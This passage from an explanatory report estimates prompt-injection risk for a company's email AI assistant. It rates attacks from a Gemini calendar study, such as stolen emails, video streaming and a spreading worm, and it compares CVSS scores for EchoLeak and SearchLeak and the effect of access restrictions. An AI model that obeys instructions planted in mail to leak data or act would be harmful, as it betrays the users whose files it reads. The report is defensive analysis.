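$$(1-0.002)^{500}\approx 0.37$$

so a team that saw no successes in 500 attempts would have learned little. It would need about 1,500 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 0.2% with 95% confidence. Even that would apply only to attacks like the ones it tried, on the version of the product it tested.

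### How the calendar study rated its threats

After a test, the team has to decide which of the failures it found matter most. Nassi and colleagues rated their 14 attacks on Gemini using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a car cybersecurity standard.

They scored the *impact* of each attack on money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and used the highest of the four. A loss of more than $10,000 is critical, for example, and so is the theft of emails. Their *likelihood* score is the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3: the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time that the attack requires, and how much the victim has to do. Most of the attacks needed a laptop, a competent programmer, the victim's email address and less than a day's work, and began when the victim asked an everyday question. By the study's definitions, this gives

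$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6}=2.5$$

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A table then combines likelihood and impact into a rating.

| Rating | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user |
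| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 are high or above, which is 71%, though the paper gives the figure as 73%.

The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. A company that read "very likely" as a forecast would expect far more attacks than anyone has recorded.

The study's lower ratings after mitigation are also fragile. Nassi and colleagues assumed five protections, including isolation between agents and confirmation by the user, and argued that an attacker would then need a cluster of powerful chips, deep expertise and several months. They changed the scores without repeating the attacks. The new average is about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If an attacker could prepare in under a month, perhaps with the help of AI agents, the average would be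 1.33, and the six threats that had fallen to medium would all become high.

Norwick would have to redo the impact scores in any case, because the study's scores are for a private individual. Disinformation ranked last, but if a financial controller believes a false summary and pays one of the $88,000 invoices that Sublime found, the loss is critical on the study's scale.

### Why EchoLeak scored 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5

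Security teams usually rank flaws by their score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The EchoLeak flaw scored 9.3. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but that the flaw's CVSS base score was 6.5, which counts as medium.

The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's lower score to the click it required. The click can account for only part of the difference, however. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw's ease of exploitation is a product of four numbers, and the one for user interaction is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act. With the other three at their highest values, the click lowers the result by

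$$8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.85\times(0.85-0.62)\approx1.05$$

The formula multiplies the reduction for needing a click by 1.08 if the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, so needing a click can lower the score by about 1.1 points, or slightly more with rounding. The two flaws are 2.8 points apart, so more than half of the gap must come from other choices, such as whether the scorer thought the damage crossed from one system to another. Reasonable people could disagree about that for a chain that runs from a mailbox through a language model to Bing.

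Microsoft's "critical" rating seems closer to what Norwick would care about. People click on links all day, and The Next Web points out that login codes and password-reset links in the inbox might still be valid when the attacker gets them.

A base score also leaves out most of what Norwick needs to know. It is the same for a trainee's mailbox and a director's, although CVSS has optional adjustments for a company's circumstances. It doesn't account for the number of attackers or how often their attempts work, and the success rate matters because a model may follow instructions in some emails and ignore them in others. Microsoft has fixed both flaws, so their scores no longer describe any risk to Norwick, but Norwick's assistant still reads strangers' mail alongside private files. OWASP is connecting its agent list to a separate scoring standard for AI, which may fill some of these gaps.

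### An illustrative estimate

The team can try to estimate the number of successful attacks directly. Suppose that five malicious emails a year reach each person's assistant and that 0.2% of them succeed:

$$1{,}000\ \text{staff}\times 5\ \text{emails}\times 0.002 = 10\ \text{successes a year}$$

These numbers are illustrative. The 0.2% is Opus 5's rate for a single attempt in Gray Swan's July test. That test counted only harmful actions, but here the rate also covers false answers. Suppose also that six of the ten successful attacks steal data, two cause unwanted actions and two produce false answers. The table shows how the total changes if Norwick restricts the assistant.

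| Version of the assistant | Thefts | Unwanted actions | False answers | Total | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Nothing |
| Read-only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Automatic sending, booking and filing |
| No outward channel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Sending, invitations, live web search, links and images in answers |
| Flow control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Tasks that the rules forbid or the planner can't foresee |

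The read-only assistant can't send or change anything, but its answers can still contain links and images, and the table's figure is based on half the thefts being able to use them. If attackers learned which channels were open, all six thefts might succeed. The version with no outward channel can still file and delete mail. Its count of zero thefts depends on a complete list of outward channels, and one overlooked image service could make the thefts possible again. The zeros for flow control depend on correct labels and rules. In benchmark tests, flow-control systems completed from a third to three-quarters of the tasks, depending on their rules.

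None of the three restrictions prevents the false answers. Norwick could also combine the first two, so that the assistant can neither change anything nor send data out. That would leave two successful attacks a year, the same as flow control, with much simpler software. Flow control is therefore worth the extra trouble mainly where an assistant has to act by itself.

The team can roughly estimate how much time employees would lose with the read-only version. If each assistant writes 2,000 messages a year and an employee needs ten seconds to check and send each one, that adds up to about 5.6 hours per person, or 5,600 hours across the company. The read-only version prevents five successful attacks, so employees spend about 1,100 hours for each one prevented. That is worthwhile if a typical successful attack steals a customer list, but not if it only deletes a lunch appointment.

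### Which assumption matters most

Norwick knows how many staff it has, but the other two inputs are guesses. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. The company was measuring all the prompts it observed, not emails to assistants, but the rise shows how quickly exposure could change.

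The attack success rate is even less certain. None of the about 6,000 emails in the public challenge extracted the secret, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05%, but PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 10% of cases.

| Assumption changed | Range | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails per person | 1 to 25 | 2 to 50 |
| Success rate | 0.05% to 10% | 2.5 to 500 |

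The success rate affects the estimate most. For the same model, using PromptArmor's figure instead of Gray Swan's raises the estimate from ten successes to 500. Norwick therefore has a strong reason to focus on testing its own product rather than on refining the rest of the calculation.

The average also hides how the successes are distributed. If the 5,000 emails are all different and succeed independently, Norwick should expect roughly ten separate incidents every year. But suppose an attacker sends one identical email to all 1,000 staff, five times a year, and each email either works on every assistant or on none. The average is still ten, but the chance of any success in a given year is

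$$1-(1-0.002)^5\approx 1\%$$

Norwick would then have no incidents for about a century on average, followed by one that affected every mailbox. The actual risk is probably between these two cases, since staff share a model but ask it different questions. Norwick can learn from small failures and improve in the first case, but it gets no warning in the second. There, a limit on how much any assistant can send and a way to switch off all the assistants at once would help most.

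The comparison between versions is more reliable than the total, because a higher success rate would raise every row of the table together. The comparison still depends on the invented split between thefts, actions and false answers, so the team should try several splits.

### Choosing controls

An instruction to the assistant such as "never share confidential data" is not a control, though it is easy to mistake for one. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business regard such instructions as suggestions. They recommend denying everything by default and then allowing what the task needs. According to TechFeed, Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who lead OWASP's project, similarly want developers to limit the damage from a compromised model instead of trying to build one that nobody can fool.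 OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard in September alongside its new list.

Too many restrictions can make the product pointless, and staff may then paste their mail into a chatbot that Norwick doesn't control. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs adding guardrails against agents with excessive access while trying to keep the agents useful. VentureBeat quotes Schneier, who calls the problem a "security trilemma" in which companies can optimise for speed, intelligence or security, but not all three.

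Norwick could give different staff different versions. Most could have an assistant that reads and drafts but can't send anything outside the company. The sales team could let its assistants send to existing customers, with an employee approving each complete message, as Meta's Rule of Two would require. The company could wait to allow overnight replies to strangers until it has a flow-control system that passes its tests.

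The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend introducing agents in stages, with more access and independence at each stage, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or return to an earlier stage. Norwick might start with 50 people and plant fake secrets in their mailboxes. It should write down in advance what would make it stop, because a team that has spent six months on a project will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

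### Who accepts what remains

Some risk remains in every version, so somebody has to accept it for the company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The security team is a poor choice of owner because it gets the blame for a leak but none of the benefit from faster replies. Norwick's head of sales would be a better owner because she would have to weigh both, provided she also has the authority to switch the assistant off.

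A useful record of her decision would state which accounts the assistant can reach, the estimate and its weakest assumption, the harms that no control prevents, and the date of the next review. It should also list events that should prompt an earlier review, such as a new connector, a new product feature or a newly published attack. Otherwise the provider could change the risk she accepted without her noticing.

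Norwick's contract may not settle what the provider owes it after a leak. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

The incident response plan also needs care. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from monitoring and keeping evidence to shutting an agent down and checking its containment before restarting it. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to act, which would exclude EchoLeak. Norwick needs one plan that covers both control incidents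 and attacks like EchoLeak, because nobody will know at first which kind has caused a leak.

The people who could be harmed most by a deployment may have no part in the decision. Norwick's mailboxes contain Ana's orders and her company's prices, but she has no say in whether Norwick's assistant can send them to someone else.

### What organisations have decided

Companies have little reason to explain such decisions publicly, so the public evidence is mostly general. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that many organisations cite the lack of strong security standards as a reason to delay or abandon agents. It considers the problem worst in the American government, where it says a risk-averse culture and fears about security keep agencies from deploying agents. It quotes CAISI as saying that these concerns "hinder adoption today".

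The think tank regards this caution as a loss because it believes agencies could gain enormous value from agents. The six cyber security agencies, whose own advice is cautious, would presumably regard some of the caution as sensible. Whether it was sensible depends largely on which agents an organisation held back. Refusing an overnight assistant that answers strangers is easy to defend, but the same worry is a weaker reason to refuse one that only drafts replies and cannot send anything.

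NIST has not yet published its overlays for assistants and agents. An organisation that waits for them postpones its decision and learns nothing about its own risk, unlike one that assesses a product and finds it too dangerous. It could make the three lists and test the exits now, and would still need to do both after the overlays were published.
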